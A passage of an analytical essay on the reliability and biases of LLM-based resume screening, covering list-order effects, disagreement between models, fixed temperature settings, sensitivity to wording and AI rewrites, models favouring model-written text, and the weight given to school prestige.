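Models sometimes favor options listed earlier instead. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank groups of four applications for jobs, loans and medical care. The first-listed applicant gained 0.11 of a position on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), a small effect from a single side check. Outside hiring, *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models increasingly chose options near the top as the list grew longer, although the right answers were spread evenly. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the model and the task, so an employer cannot correct for it without testing its own setup.

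Allowing ties is of limited help. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, the models tied every group of applications that differed only in a name, a hobby or a neighborhood, and never tied applications of differing quality. But two real candidates almost never submit the same text, and Castleman and colleagues found that models do not reliably abstain from choosing when equally qualified candidates have different resumes.

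Suppose the insurer's software shows resumes to the model in alphabetical order. Dana always comes before Robin, and with a model like Nemotron-3-Ultra this order helps Robin. Rerunning the comparison would give the same answer and look like confirmation. Only a run in the reverse order would expose the problem. A tool that scores each resume separately avoids it.

### The choice of model

The four models in the study by Roy and colleagues also used the 0-to-100 scale differently. For each model, the researchers found the cutoff that best reproduced its own decisions to shortlist or reject resumes. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 65 is therefore above the cutoff for the first two models and below it for the others. The best cutoff's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of shortlisted and rejected resumes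 that it sorts correctly) was 98.7% for Nemotron-3-Ultra but only about 79% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. With those two, whether a resume is shortlisted can depend on whether the employer asks for a score or a decision.

Other tests found similar gaps. All 100 of Kinsky's scores from the small Gemma model were higher than all 50 from Gemini. In Webster's audit, the fast and slow versions of Gemini differed by almost 30 points on the same weak resume. *Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025) compared Claude, GPT and Gemini and found significant differences between average scores in four of eight conditions. It also varied what the prompt disclosed about the employer, such as whether it was a multinational or a startup. GPT's scores changed strongly with this context, Gemini's partly and Claude's hardly at all. Such changes are not necessarily errors, since a startup may want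 different people, but they mean that two employers who paste in the same job description can get different results for reasons they never considered.

These differences are mainly in the level of the scores. They would be harmless if every model put the candidates in the same order, because an employer could move the cutoff or take the top 50. Evidence from other kinds of text suggests that the order changes too. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies read 1,946 transcripts of executives answering analysts' questions and score them on 13 measures, at temperature 0 and with identical instructions. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. If the scores are roughly normal, two models with that correlation would put about a third of all pairs of transcripts in opposite orders.

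How well the models agreed depended heavily on what they were measuring. The correlation was 0.85 for the positive or negative tone of a text but 0.32 for integrity. Precise instructions did not help. The lowest correlation, 0.23, came from a task that only required counting specific words, such as names and dates, and dividing by the length of the text. The study used inexpensive models from late 2025, and newer ones disagreed less but still disagreed. Nobody has shown whether job fit is more like tone or integrity in this respect, but it seems closer to integrity because a reader has to infer it from scattered evidence.

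### Fixing the settings

A vendor might reply that it could give the same resume the same score every time by using a single model at temperature 0, scoring each resume separately and storing the result.

Lowering the temperature reduces the variation in scores but usually doesn't eliminate it. In Yagubyan's experiment with chatbot answers, the share of verdicts that went against the model's own majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. A user of HackerRank's tool, whom Kinsky cites, got scores of 27, 34, 32, 34, 34 and 30 in six runs at temperature 0. Storing the first score would hide the remaining variation, but that score would still be only one of several the tool might have produced.

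A more serious problem with the reply is that a stable score can be wrong, as Laya's scores were. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient and most severe models differed by 219 points on average, while lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 changed no model's average by more than 9 points. With a pass mark of 600, one consistently severe model failed many essays that human graders had passed, and these made up 56% of all the essays. The human grades are imperfect too, but their errors could hardly explain so many failures.

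*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model estimated fans' ratings of an event from their written comments. The model scored each of 11,020 responses three times. All three scores were identical for 80.9% of the responses, and nearly all the others differed by one point. The scores agreed with the fans' actual ratings only 67% of the time.

Fixing the settings can turn an applicant's bad luck into a permanent disadvantage. Suppose the model assigns almost equal probability to grades of 84 and 78 for both Robin and Dana. At temperature 1, each of them has a fair chance of either grade. At temperature 0, a trivial difference between their resumes may give Dana 84 and Robin 78 on every run, and Dana's six-point lead will look reliable to the insurer. Fixed settings let an auditor reproduce and investigate the score, but they don't make the order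 of Dana and Robin any less arbitrary.

### Which kinds of variation change a ranking

Every model in Sunkavalli's data scored every essay three times, so these sources can be compared. Lasting differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the variation in scores, and some models being stricter than others overall accounted for 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from models disagreeing about particular essays, and 7.8% came from score changes between reruns.

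A model's overall strictness raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect how one model ranks essays on one topic. Without it, the remaining variance is 56.7 + 14.3 + 7.8 = 78.8. Two runs of the same model share all of this except the rerun variation (7.8), which gives a correlation of (56.7 + 14.3) ÷ 78.8, or about 0.90. Two different models share only the differences between essays, which gives 56.7 ÷ 78.8, or about 0.72. By the formula for random pairs, a rerun would reverse about 14% of pairs and a change of model about 24%. These figures come from essays scored at a temperature of 0.7, so they are only a rough guide to resumes. The gap between the two percentages would be wider at temperature 0, because the temperature setting caused between 38% and 100% of the rerun variation, depending on the model.

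| What varies | Can it change the order of applicants? | Can it change who passes a fixed cutoff? | Does an identical rerun reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling or batch size | Yes, mostly between close candidates | Yes, near the cutoff | Yes |
| Position in the list | Yes, if the model compares resumes | Not if it scores them separately | No |
| Overall strictness of the model | Not if one model scores everyone | Yes | No |
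| The model's view of particular resumes | Yes | Yes | No |

A vendor that reruns its tool on unchanged resumes and reports a high reliability has therefore tested only the kind of variation in the first row. That variation still matters for short lists, since the top fives in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues were unstable. But an employer who switches vendors will probably reorder more candidates than one who runs the same tool twice.

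Strictness can also affect the order if the model changes while applications are still coming in. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the average score, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Talenteria told Privacy International that it releases a new version of its product about once a month, sometimes with a new model or new scoring logic. Suppose Dana applies to the insurer on the 1st and Robin on the 20th, and an update in between makes the tool 13 points stricter on a scale of 100, as the largest of those shifts would. Robin now ranks well below Dana because of the date. If the insurer rescored Dana's resume on the 20th, the two would be level.

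## How a candidate describes their experience

Two people equally suited to a job rarely describe their experience in the same way, and few applicants know which description a tool will score higher. Rescoring an unchanged resume cannot measure the effect of presentation, so tests must vary the wording, structure, length or layout while keeping the qualifications fixed. Any resulting change in score is measurement error, unless the presentation itself indicates how well the person would do the job.

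### When wording is evidence

The way candidates describe their experience is sometimes evidence of their ability. If the insurer wants someone to rewrite its policies in plain English, the resume is a sample of the work. Writing can also be a signal in the economists' sense, something that takes good candidates less effort than weak ones, so that mainly good candidates do it. Suppose Dana can tailor a resume to the insurer's posting in an hour, while someone who barely understands data engineering would need a weekend. A well-tailored resume is then some evidence of ability, even though the job doesn't involve tailoring resumes.

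Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, contrast this "signaling view" with a "clarity view", in which good writing only makes the facts easier to see. On the clarity view, a badly written resume causes an error by hiding how well the candidate fits the job, and better writing removes the error.

An employer could take candidates with the same qualifications and check whether those who write in the style a screening tool rewards later do the job better. If they do, the tool is partly measuring fit when it rewards that style. The answer may differ between jobs, and it can change when a new writing tool makes the style easy to produce.

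### One task described in three ways

The insurer's posting asks for experience in "building and scheduling data pipelines". Robin has done this for freight companies and could describe the work in at least three ways. The scores below are invented but consistent with how each method works.

| Robin's description | Keywords found, out of 2 | Cosine with the requirement | Grade from an LLM screener, out of 10 |
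|---|---|---|---|
| Built and scheduled data pipelines for stock records | 2 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Wrote programs that copied stock records to accounting every night | 0 | 0.72 | 8 |
| Made sure accounting had correct stock figures every morning | 0 | 0.55 | 4 |

The keyword counter counts "data pipeline" and "schedule" in any grammatical form, so it gives the second description no credit. The embedding model gives it partial credit, and an LLM screener can infer that a program that copies records every night is a scheduled data pipeline.

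The first two descriptions report the same work, so any difference between their scores is error. The third leaves out the programs, so someone who checked the figures by hand could also have written it. Its low score is still an error, since Robin's fit is the same, but no tool could correct it from the text alone except by guessing. Similarly, Zhao and Wei warn that language models filling in sparse resumes may turn plausible general knowledge into false evidence about a person's career.

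Combining methods may help, since each one misses something. *Synapse* (2026), which describes a system for matching people to jobs, reports that rankings were most robust when the system combined embeddings, word matching, structural analysis and LLM reasoning, although the hand-labeled test set was small.

Applicants can also reword their resumes to use the employer's exact terms. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025), a piece of careers advice, considers this legitimate if the skills are real. Robin can honestly replace "programs that copied stock records" with "data pipelines", but adding Airflow, which Robin has never used, would be false. The advice helps only applicants who know that the two phrases mean the same thing, and career changers are less likely to know this.

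### The same facts in five forms

Chen and Xiao measured how much presentation matters when the facts stay the same. They took the skills and tasks for 17 jobs from O*NET, a public database of occupations, and invented six candidates for each job: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They produced five versions of each candidate's resume. One had ordinary bullet points. The others had redundant summary sentences, paragraphs instead of bullets, prose polished in the style of an AI writing tool, or jumbled text like that which software extracts from some files. An automatic check for missing facts and added skills rejected five of the 510 resumes.

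Each model scored every resume separately. Chen and Xiao compared the scores of pairs of candidates for the same job, first with both resumes in the original form and then with both in one of the other forms. The flip rate is the share of these pairwise decisions that changed.

| System | Stronger candidate scored higher | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
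| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 48.8% | 4.0% |
| TF-IDF (word matching) | 47.6% | 5.2% |

Even the model that was best at recognizing stronger candidates changed its decision on almost three pairs in ten.

The two word-matching methods, TF-IDF and BM25, look much more stable, but the test was easy for them. TF-IDF is a form of term-frequency weighting, and BM25 refines it by giving less credit for repetition. The rewritten resumes deliberately kept many phrases from the job requirements, so most of what these methods count was still there. None of the rewrites set out to state the same fact in other words, as Robin's second description does. Although the two methods were consistent, they did no better than chance at picking the stronger candidate.

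Chen and Xiao write that the models "reversed" these decisions, which is too strong. Their formula also counts changes from a clear order to a tie, or from a tie to a clear order, and their second measure, Kendall's τ, suggests that most of the changes were of this kind. Without ties, τ equals 1 − 2 × (the share of pairs in opposite orders), so a flip rate of 29.6% would give a τ of about 0.41. They report an average of 0.755 for Llama 3.1. Changes that involve ties still matter in a sorted list, but the models probably reversed far fewer than 29.6% of the pairs.

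In another respect, the design may understate the problem. Both resumes in a pair always switched to the new form together, so any bonus a model gives to all polished resumes cancels out. In a real pool, Dana's resume may be polished and Robin's not, and the bonus then affects their order.

The prompt format also affected the results. Chat models are trained on requests wrapped in a particular markup. Using that markup raised the share of pairs that Llama 3.1 ordered correctly from 62.2% to 78.1% and lowered its flip rate from 35.7% to 29.6%. With Gemma, it doubled the share of correctly ordered pairs from 28.7% to 57.6% but raised the flip rate from 36.3% to 45.6%, so a change that makes a screener more valid can also make it less stable.

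Chen and Xiao broke down Qwen2.5's flips by type of rewrite. Jumbled extraction caused the most, at 47.2%, followed by AI polish at 40.4%, paragraphs at 38.0% and added summary sentences at 25.2%. This is one weak model, so the order may not hold for others. If it does, applicants usually never see the most harmful presentation of their experience, because the employer's software extracts the text after they upload the file.

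All six models date from 2024 and have only two to eight billion parameters. They plausibly represent a cheap tool that runs on an employer's own computers, but not the best models now on sale.

### Larger and newer models

Castleman and colleagues ran the closest test of stronger models. They made reworded copies of the same resume, added names or awards that suggested a different race or gender, and asked each model to choose the better candidate or declare a tie. For software engineering jobs, Llama 3.1 8B, the most valid model in Chen and Xiao's test, declared a tie for 18% of these equal pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 99%, GPT-5 for 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 for 95%.

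A model can reach a high rate of ties on equal pairs by declaring ties too readily. Llama 3.3 70B declared a tie for 96% of the equal pairs, but also for 26% of the pairs in which one candidate was better qualified. GPT-5 chose the better candidate in 94% of these pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 97%.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse outside the main test. GPT-5 recognized 84% of ties between nurse practitioners, and Claude Sonnet 4 recognized 82% when the researchers started from real software engineers' resumes. When a language model rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 95% to 72%, so the wording of the employer's prompt can matter as well as the wording of the resume. The copies also differed in names or awards, so wording may not explain every failure to recognize a tie.

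These models also had an advantage over those in Chen and Xiao's test because they saw both resumes side by side and could check whether they contained the same facts. A model that scores resumes separately has to give the same score to two that contain the same facts, without comparing them. Employers face a trade-off because side-by-side comparison makes it easier for a model to look past wording but brings back the effects of the order in which resumes appear.

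Nobody seems to have published a flip-rate test on the strongest models of late 2026. The results from Castleman and colleagues give good reason to expect lower rates than Chen and Xiao found, but they do not show how much lower the rates would be when a tool scores each resume separately.

### What an AI rewrite does to a ranking

Many applicants now ask a chatbot to tailor their resume to a posting. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) simulated what happens when every applicant in a pool does this. The simulation used real resumes and postings from before ChatGPT, across eight occupations, and had three open-weight models rewrite each resume ten times in succession. Each resume's score was its similarity to the posting.

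Rewriting the resumes once replaced more than half of the top five in a pool of 20, compared with an average of 75% if a new top five were drawn at random. The rewrite made every resume look like a better match for the job and made competing resumes more alike.

Much of the improvement came from invented content. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences had no support in the original resume. Once Pappalardo removed or replaced the unsupported content, nearly all of the apparent gain disappeared, and so did the added similarity between applicants. But more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. This share is the better estimate of the effect of presentation alone, although the rewrites may also have dropped facts from the originals.

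The study used similarity as a stand-in for real screening. Similarity is a fair model of an embedding tool, but an LLM screener might react differently. The original top five were not necessarily the best candidates, so the displacement shows that the ranking is sensitive, not that it got worse. But the candidates' fit did not change, so the two rankings cannot both be right.

When rewriting makes resumes more alike, it can make the ranking less accurate, even if every rewrite is honest. If rewriting halved the differences due to fit in the insurer's pool and left the errors unchanged, reliability would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the ranking would put 25 percent of random pairs in the wrong order instead of 15 percent.

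Scores can also rise substantially without any change in the candidate. *Synapse* includes a tool that repeatedly rewrites a resume and keeps the versions that the system scores higher. It raised the scores of 100 randomly chosen resumes by a median of 62%. If only some applicants use such a tool, the others will fall in the ranking. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that unequal access to AI writing tools, and unequal knowledge of how to use them, can make hiring decisions less accurate.

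### Models that prefer model-written text

An AI rewrite might also help regardless of the job posting, if screening models favor text that a model wrote. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 resumes that people had written before language models were common. They removed the opening summary from each and had a model write a new one from the rest of the resume. The same model then compared the two summaries, in random order and without a job description, and picked the one it rated stronger.

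After statistical controls for length, tone, complexity and similar features, GPT-4o picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%, a gap of 82 percentage points. The gap was at least 67 points for all five larger models, 28 for Mistral 7B and about 12 for a three-billion-parameter Llama. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, showed no preference for its own summaries.

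Such controls cannot capture everything that makes one summary better than another, so Xu and colleagues also had people judge a sample of the pairs. The three models in this check still chose their own summaries in cases where the judges thought the human-written one was better.

They then simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Five candidates each entered twice, once with each summary, and the model filled four interview slots. The versions with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to get a slot, depending on the occupation, and the advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

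A model that picks its own text over a person's may prefer model-written text in general, rather than its own in particular. If each model favored only its own writing, Dana's score would depend on whether Dana had happened to use the same model as the insurer. Across many employers, the effect would be much like noise. If all models favor model-written text, anyone who writes without AI loses points everywhere, which is a bias.

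The evidence favors a shared taste for model-written text over a tendency of each model to prefer its own. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their own summaries with other models', DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own by 12 to 16 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, 77% to 95% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may not exist. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies of self-preference and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the models' uncertainty about which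 answer was better. Neither reanalysis used resumes.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test with newer models in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. They had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the scorers saw only the cover letters, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.45 points on average, and those written by Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a laptop, lost 0.53. When the scorers also saw the resumes, the largest average gain shrank to 0.12. Some models still favored their own letters, by up to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

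Small differences like these can still move people across a cutoff. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by resume alone, then added the letters and counted how many candidates fell out of the top 25. About two did even when everyone used the same writing model. In the worst combination, where the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, another 1.8 fell out. Models wrote every letter in this test, so it didn't measure what happens to applicants who write their own. The commercial products that Privacy International tested scored generic ChatGPT resumes above human-written ones, which suggests that these applicants may be at a disadvantage.

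Scorers gave the most weight to similarity to the job advertisement, nearly three times as much as to the next feature, readability. Much of what looks like favoritism between models therefore seems to be a preference for tailored wording, which some models produce more readily than others.

Simple fixes had mixed results against the preference that Xu and colleagues found. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut Llama 3.3 70B's gap from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Adding the votes of two small models cut GPT-4o's gap to 30. Two random votes would have cut it to 41, so much of the improvement may come from replacing bias with noise.

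### Clearer writing and cheaper writing

If tailored, polished writing came mainly from better candidates, a tool that rewarded it would be measuring fit. Two large studies of human employers on online labor markets seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether such writing signals a better candidate.

Van Inwegen and colleagues ran a field experiment with 480,948 people who joined a freelance platform in the summer of 2021. For a randomly chosen half, a program underlined spelling and grammar mistakes in their profile description, which served as their resume, and suggested improvements in style. People with the program were 8% more likely to be hired within the study period (a relative increase, 95% interval 3% to 13%).

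Employers privately rated workers who had the program 8.84 out of 10 on average, and the others 8.835. If good writing had been a signal of ability, the program would have disguised weak workers as good ones, and employers should have rated the workers who had it lower. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped employers see ability that was already there.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because only about 7% of the hires in the group with the program (8 out of 108) were extra. Even much lower ratings for those workers would barely change the average. The 95% interval for the group's average rating extends down to 8.74, so if the other hires were unaffected, the extra workers could have been rated more than a point lower. The experiment rules out a severe loss of information but could have missed a smaller one.

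Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the short proposals that programmers send with their bids on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal addressed the job. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a sample where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also gave employers information about workers, because those who spent more time on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to complete the job.

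After AI writing tools spread, employers paid a much smaller premium for tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took more effort were less tailored.

To estimate the effect of losing the information in proposals, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data collected before the tools existed, then removed that information entirely. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These percentages describe a hypothetical market, although they are sometimes quoted as AI's effect on actual hiring. Employers lost almost nothing in the simulation, because the less able workers also charged less.

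The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The 2021 program corrected what people had already written about themselves, and it helped mainly the weakest writers. It could not read a job posting or invent a relevant project. The later tools could write what used to require effort and understanding from the applicant. A spelling mistake in Robin's resume is probably weak evidence of how well Robin programs, so correcting it removes a source of error. A paragraph explaining how Robin would move the insurer's claims records to a new database used to be evidence that Robin understood the problem, but it no longer sets Robin apart once a chatbot can write it for anyone.

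The studies do not truly conflict, because neither result shows that AI writing help always makes hiring more accurate or that it never does. The experiment gave the program only to some new members of a large market, so it cannot show what happens when everyone has one. Some of the 8% may have come at the expense of other applicants.

The change in what tailoring means is the more worrying result for automated screening. The human employers on Freelancer.com noticed that tailored proposals had lost their value and adjusted. Software adjusts only if someone checks its scores against later job performance. The models that Pagan and colleagues tested in 2026 still rewarded similarity to the advertisement more than any other feature of a letter. If a screener was trained on hires made in 2021, rewarding tailoring could have been justified then but be a mistake now, even though its code is the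 same.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the arrival of an AI cover-letter tool on the same platform. After the tool arrived, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, and it fell more among experienced employers. Employers relied less on the letters and gave more weight to workers' past jobs, which helps Dana, who has five years at two large firms, more than Robin.

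## School and employer names as evidence of ability

Pedigree is the prestige of the schools and employers on a resume. Dana's resume names a well-known university and two large firms, while Robin's names a warehouse and several freight companies.

Nair and colleagues list pedigree among the sources of noise in screening scores. Noise isn't quite the right word, because a tool that favors a famous university will favor it every time. If the preference is a mistake, it is a bias against everyone who went elsewhere. But it may not be a mistake. The case for rewarding pedigree has three premises:

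1. People from prestigious schools and employers do the job better on average.
2. Someone who has read the rest of the resume still learns something from the name.
3. The screening tool gives the name only as much weight as that extra information deserves.

If only the third is false, the name should still get some weight, and the error is the difference between that weight and the weight the tool gives it.

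### Prestige and performance

Graduates of higher-ranked universities seem to perform modestly better. In a study described in a *Harvard Business Review* article reprinted by NZ Herald, researchers followed 28,339 students from 294 universities for two months as they worked in international teams on consulting projects for real companies. After controls for age, gender and year of study, performance improved by 1.9% for every 1,000 places higher in a ranking of more than 30,000 universities. Students from a top university outperformed those from an average one, about 10,000 places lower, by 19%.

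Applicants for the same job usually come from a much narrower range. The same rate implies a difference of about 0.4% between two universities 200 places apart. Students from higher-ranked universities also had better English, wrote better and knew more about the project's subject. An employer can partly see all of these without knowing where the students studied. They were no more motivated than the others, and some were less friendly and more prone to conflict with their teams.

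Personnel records show a similar pattern among employees. Araki, Kawaguchi and Onozuka (2015), in *University Prestige, Performance Evaluation, and Promotion*, studied two Japanese manufacturers with about 6,000 and 8,000 employees. Graduates of more prestigious universities tended to get better performance evaluations, which was the main reason the companies promoted them faster. The evaluations were subjective, so a manager who admired a university may have rated its graduates too generously. But the records cover only people the companies had hired. If applicants from less prestigious universities had to be stronger in other ways to be hired, the gap would have been larger among all applicants than among employees.

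Pay is weaker evidence, because employers may pay for the name itself. *Attending an Ivy Plus college doesn't guarantee a higher salary* (Shin, 2023) describes an influential 2002 report which found that good students at other colleges later earned as much on average as graduates of the most elite ones. It also cites newer research which found that an elite college does help people get elite jobs. *University Selectivity, Initial Job Quality, and Longer-Run Salary* (Weinstein, 2017) compared American students with similar scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. One year after graduation, those with high scores earned 12% less if their university ranked 35 places lower within its region. After ten years the gap had disappeared. This is what one would expect if employers relied on the name at first and then learned how good people were, although graduates may also have moved to regions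 with better jobs.

### What a name adds to the rest of the resume

Suppose that graduates of Dana's university average 0.3 standard deviations higher in fit than the insurer's other applicants. Fit has a standard deviation of 10 points in this pool, so the difference is 3 points. Giving every graduate 3 extra points would count most of this advantage twice. If the graduates are better data engineers, the rest of their resumes should already show it, and their scores will already be 3 points higher on average.

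The shrinkage formula gives the right bonus. If two applicants have the same score but belong to different groups, their estimates differ only by

bonus = (1 − r) × difference between the group averages

Here r is the reliability, within each group, of a score based on everything except the name. If r is 0.8, the bonus for the name should be 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations, or 0.6 points. Adding the full 3 points to the estimate gives the name five times the weight it should have.

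| Reliability of the rest of the evidence | Justified bonus, in standard deviations | In points | Overweighting if the tool adds all 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 10 times |

If the insurer ranked its 1,000 applicants by estimated fit, an excess of 2.4 points would be enough to lift one graduate from about 84th place to 50th, the last place on the shortlist.

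The formula assumes that the score is equally fair to both groups, but a resume may miss some qualities altogether. If graduates of Dana's university learn new systems unusually fast, and nothing else on a resume shows this, their scores will be too low on average and the bonus for the university's name should be larger. An employer that relies on this argument needs evidence that the hidden advantage exists.

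The 3-point difference also has to hold among people who apply for this job. A university's best graduates may never apply to an insurance company, and the university's general reputation would then overstate the ability of those who do apply.

Araki and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people who already have a job. In their model, an employer starts with a guess about a new employee's hidden ability, based on the university, and corrects it after each annual evaluation. After x years,

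weight on the university = 1 ÷ (1 + kx)

where k is the variance in hidden ability divided by the variance in one year's luck. This is the 1 − r of the shrinkage formula, with r rising as evaluations accumulate. Araki and colleagues estimate that the employer's uncertainty, measured as a variance, halves in about three to four years, which puts k between 1/4 and 1/3. After five years, the university keeps between 38% and 44% of its original weight, and after ten years less than 30%. (The useful things a graduate learned at university are a separate term in the model, and that term does not fade.)

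A screening tool cannot discount Dana's university this much, because it doesn't have Dana's evaluations. In the model, every employer knows how well a worker has performed, but a resume usually gives only job titles, dates and the applicant's own account. Five years of work should still reduce the university's weight, but less than they would for Dana's current manager.

Better direct evidence has the same effect. Japanese employers often use scores on the SPI, a standardized aptitude test, alongside university rank. Yoshida and Toyonaga (2025), in *Cursory Screening?*, point out that these scores capture differences between graduates of the same university, which the university's name cannot do.

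### Recruiters' preferences and what software learns from them

Human recruiters sometimes give names far more weight than these calculations could justify. TaxProf Blog's *Only Graduates of 'Top 5' Schools Land the Best Jobs* (2011) quotes an account of research by the sociologist Lauren Rivera on leading law firms, investment banks and consultancies. These firms focused on a few target schools, such as Harvard, Yale and Princeton, and more or less ignored everyone else. Applicants from other schools could not make up for the name with other evidence, because the firms didn't look at it.

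Reading applications takes time, so a firm that needs 50 good people may find them with the least effort at target schools, if applicants there are stronger on average. This justification for using target schools is weaker when software reads the resumes, because it can read a thousand more with little extra time or money.

Judgments of prestige may also reflect personal taste. *Computational Group Selection* (2021) summarizes research on hiring at elite firms in which employers preferred candidates who shared their leisure interests, often valuing this more than productivity. Some of these interests, such as golf, are expensive, so the preference favored people from wealthy families.

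A model trained on past hires can copy such preferences even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the insurer's recruiters used to hire 30% of applicants from Dana's university and 10% of equally good applicants from elsewhere. The odds of being hired were then about 3.9 times as high for applicants from Dana's university (0.3/0.7 compared with 0.1/0.9). A standard statistical model that predicts hiring would learn this ratio as the value of the university's name. Adding the university to a resume would raise an applicant's predicted chance of being hired from 50% to 79%, even though the name carried no information about fit.

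A model trained on thousands of recruiters' decisions can be less noisy than the recruiters, but it keeps the preferences they share. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) describe a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from mostly male hires to penalize resumes containing the word "women". Deleting school names may not remove a preference for certain schools, because a model can pick up the same preference from hobbies, cities or student clubs.

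Language models learn mainly from general text rather than from one employer's decisions, but they still associate certain jobs with certain schools. Gupta and Ranjan (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, found strong associations between important technology jobs and a few elite universities. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, report that about 72% of the models' suggestions favored top-ranked universities, which had less than 9% of actual enrollment. These associations do not prove that a model would score Dana higher than an equally qualified graduate of another university. To test this, researchers change only the school's name on a resume.

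### Changing the name of the school

Iso and colleagues took 400 pairs of real resumes and job descriptions from 40 occupations and made 80 versions of each pair by varying the applicant's name and school. They then had 12 language models rate, from 1 to 10, how well each resume matched the job.

School effects outlasted the effects of applicants' names. In Llama 3.1, for example, the reported effects of gender and race had vanished, but the school still affected ratings in 40% of occupations, compared with 20% for the previous version. This sounds like a large problem, but the percentage counts occupations with any detectable effect, whatever its size. Averaged over groups of occupations, Llama 3.1's largest school effect was about 0.03 points out of 10. The effects for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI models in the test, were almost exactly zero. (Averages can hide effects that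 go in opposite directions in different occupations.)

The results reveal little about the effect of prestige. The schools fell into four groups: Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges. Iso and colleagues report how the models rated graduates of historically Black colleges and women's colleges relative to Ivy League graduates, but these comparisons mix prestige with race and gender. They give no such figures for the lesser-known colleges, which would have isolated prestige best. In several cases the models rated the less prestigious group higher. The first Llama model rated graduates of historically Black colleges up to 0.46 points above Ivy League graduates, though it was hardly better than chance at matching resumes to jobs.

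The prompt also told the models to consider educational background. A model that raised its rating for Harvard was arguably following instructions.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache made a more direct comparison by keeping a candidate's credentials the same while changing the name, the university or the journal of a publication. They ran three experiments with four inexpensive models, making 4,320 calls in total. The 30 scenarios included hiring research scientists. In the first experiment, candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scored 7.76 out of 10 on average, and those from the unranked University of Guayaquil in Ecuador scored 7.46, a gap of 0.30 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.42). Changing the ethnic origin of the candidate's name had no clear effect.

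MIT and Guayaquil differ in country as well as prestige, so the second experiment added a prestigious university in Mexico and a little-known one in the United States.

| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| High prestige | 7.76 (MIT) | 7.53 (National Autonomous University of Mexico) |
| Low prestige | 7.47 (Framingham State) | 7.45 (Guayaquil) |

Averaging across the rows and columns gives an effect of 0.19 points for prestige and 0.13 for country. In the hiring scenarios alone, the effect was 0.16 points for prestige and 0.19 for country. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that the models respond mainly to prestige, but three of the four averages lie within 0.08 points of each other, and only MIT stands out. The models may give higher scores for MIT in particular rather than raising scores with each step in prestige.

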